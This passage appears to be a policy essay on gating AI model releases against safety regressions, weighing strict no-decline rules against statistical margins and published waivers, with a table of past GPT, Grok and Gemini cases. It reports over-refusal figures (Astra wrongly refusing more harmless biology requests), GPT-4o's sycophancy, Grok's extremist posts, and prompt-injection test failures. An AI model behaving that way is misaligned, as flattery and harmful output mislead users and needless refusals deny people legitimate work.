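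Companies must send the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which could help it spot a grader's mistakes. They need to publish only a summary of the report, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or substantially modify an existing one. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The act doesn't require them to compare the new version with the old one category by category, and ordinary regressions on self-harm or hate fall outside its definition of catastrophic risk.

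### The argument over a strict rule

A strict rule would stop any release that does worse than its predecessor in any category. The best argument for it is that gains in one category don't help the people affected by a decline in another. In simulated self-harm conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was three times that of the version it replaced. The same model's better answers to clinicians do little for someone in a suicidal crisis.

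A strict rule would also remove an incentive to accept losses in one category in exchange for gains in another. If only the average counts, a developer can improve whichever category is easiest to fix and let a small category get worse.

The main objection is that almost nothing would pass. Suppose two versions are equally safe, and each of eight scores is as likely to fall as to rise. The chance that none falls is

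$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^8 \approx 0.4\%.$$

Even a safer model with an 80% chance of holding steady in each category would pass only 17% of the time.

Of Google's nine releases from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, four would have passed a rule that blocks any increase in text, multilingual or image violations. If the rule also covered unjustified refusals, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have passed. The rule would have stopped Gemini 3 Flash because multilingual violations rose by 0.1 points, even though text violations and unjustified refusals fell by much more.

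Blocking a release can also prolong a worse problem. The October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant fixed most of its mental health failures, but its extremism score fell slightly. If OpenAI had blocked any release in which a category got worse, people with symptoms of psychosis or mania would have had to keep using the August model until OpenAI fixed the extremism score.

Some losses are also deliberate or at least worth accepting. Astra mishandled 0.2% of the most severe biology requests in OpenAI's test, down from 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless biology requests, up from 1.1%. SecureBio, an outside tester, found the same trade-off with the full safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2%, but allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%. Biologists may reasonably object to the extra refusals, but that would be an odd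 reason to keep the older model.

The objections are convincing against a rule that treats every decline in a category alike, but much weaker against one that accounts for chance and the severity of the harm.

### Strict margins and written waivers

A compromise would have two parts:

- **Severe harms:** The developer must rule out, with 95% confidence, a loss of more than 2 points from the previous version. This applies to self-harm, mental health crises, sexual content involving minors, extremism, violent wrongdoing and prompt injection (hidden instructions in a web page or file that try to take control of the model).
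- **Everything else:** A statistically significant loss, or any loss of more than 5 points, needs a published waiver before release.

The waiver should state the size of the loss, who is likely to be affected, why the developer is releasing the model anyway, what result would trigger a rollback, and when the problem must be fixed. The EU code is a useful precedent because it requires companies to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their case for a model's safety would no longer hold.

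The person who signs the waiver shouldn't be in charge of the product. The code similarly recommends that at least one executive oversee risk without also running research or product development.

In the GPT-5.3 Instant system card, OpenAI came close to granting a waiver for the model's regression on sexual content. It reported the regression, pointed to ChatGPT's safeguards and said it was improving them, but it gave no deadline and no score at which it would withdraw the model.

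Waivers could easily become a formality, like the stock sentence about false positives in Google's model cards. Requiring each waiver to include specific numbers and a deadline would make that less likely, because outsiders could check them against the next release.

The 2-point margin makes sense because losses matter more when a score is close to perfect. thezvi points out in *GPT 5.5* that GPT-5.5 scored 96.3% on a prompt injection test where GPT-5.4 Thinking had scored 99.8%. The score fell by only 3.5 points, but the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, about 18 times as high. thezvi doubts that the test was realistic, given the older model's near-perfect score. Still, a loss of this size would have passed a 5-point margin if the test was large enough.

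The largest cost is in test cases. If a tenth of outcomes flip between versions, holding the six severe categories to 2 points in one language and to 5 points in nine others would take

$$6 \times 1{,}550 + 6 \times 9 \times 250 = 22{,}800 \text{ cases}.$$

A large company could afford that, though speakers of the other nine languages would get weaker protection. OpenAI's extremism test appears to have only 53 conversations, far too few for a 2-point margin, so this gate would first lead to larger tests.

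The gate would still allow a loss of just under 2 points at each of five releases, or nearly 10 points in total, so the developer should also compare each new version with a fixed snapshot from about a year earlier. The severe-harm rule could also have delayed the October 2025 mental health update, because a small extremism test couldn't have ruled out a 2-point loss. An exception for urgent repairs would let the developer begin a staged release while it ran the extra test cases needed, provided that no severe-harm category's score had fallen significantly.

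The table applies the gate to past cases. "Caught but released" means the developer's own tests detected the loss before release. "Missed for lack of cases" means the test had too few conversations to distinguish a real loss from chance. The false alarm is the hate score that OpenAI traced to permitted translation requests. Scores are OpenAI's not_unsafe metric unless the table gives another measure.

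| Case | Change | Under this gate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, sycophancy (April 2025) | No score | No effect without a sycophancy test | Missed for lack of a test |
| Grok, extremist posts (July 2025) | No score | No effect unless xAI tested the live instructions | Missed for lack of a test |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, mental health | 0.944 → 0.883 | Block | Caught but released |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, self-harm | 0.923 → 0.895 | Block | Caught but released |
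| GPT-5.3 Instant, sexual content | 0.926 → 0.866 | Waiver | Caught but released |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking, prompt injection | 99.8% → 96.3% resisted | Block | Caught but released |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking, hate | 0.943 → 0.868 | Waiver, unless corrected grading removes the loss | False alarm, at least in part |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, gore | 0.867 → 0.703 | Waiver | Caught but released |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, extremism | 1.000 → 0.943 | Block until OpenAI runs more cases | Missed for lack of cases |
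| GPT-5.5 Instant, sexual content involving minors | 0.845 → 0.810 | Block until OpenAI runs more cases | Missed for lack of cases |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, simulated self-harm (August 2026) | 0.967 → 0.901 | Block | Caught but released |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, multilingual safety | Violations up 5.4 points | Waiver, with results for each language and harm | Caught but released |
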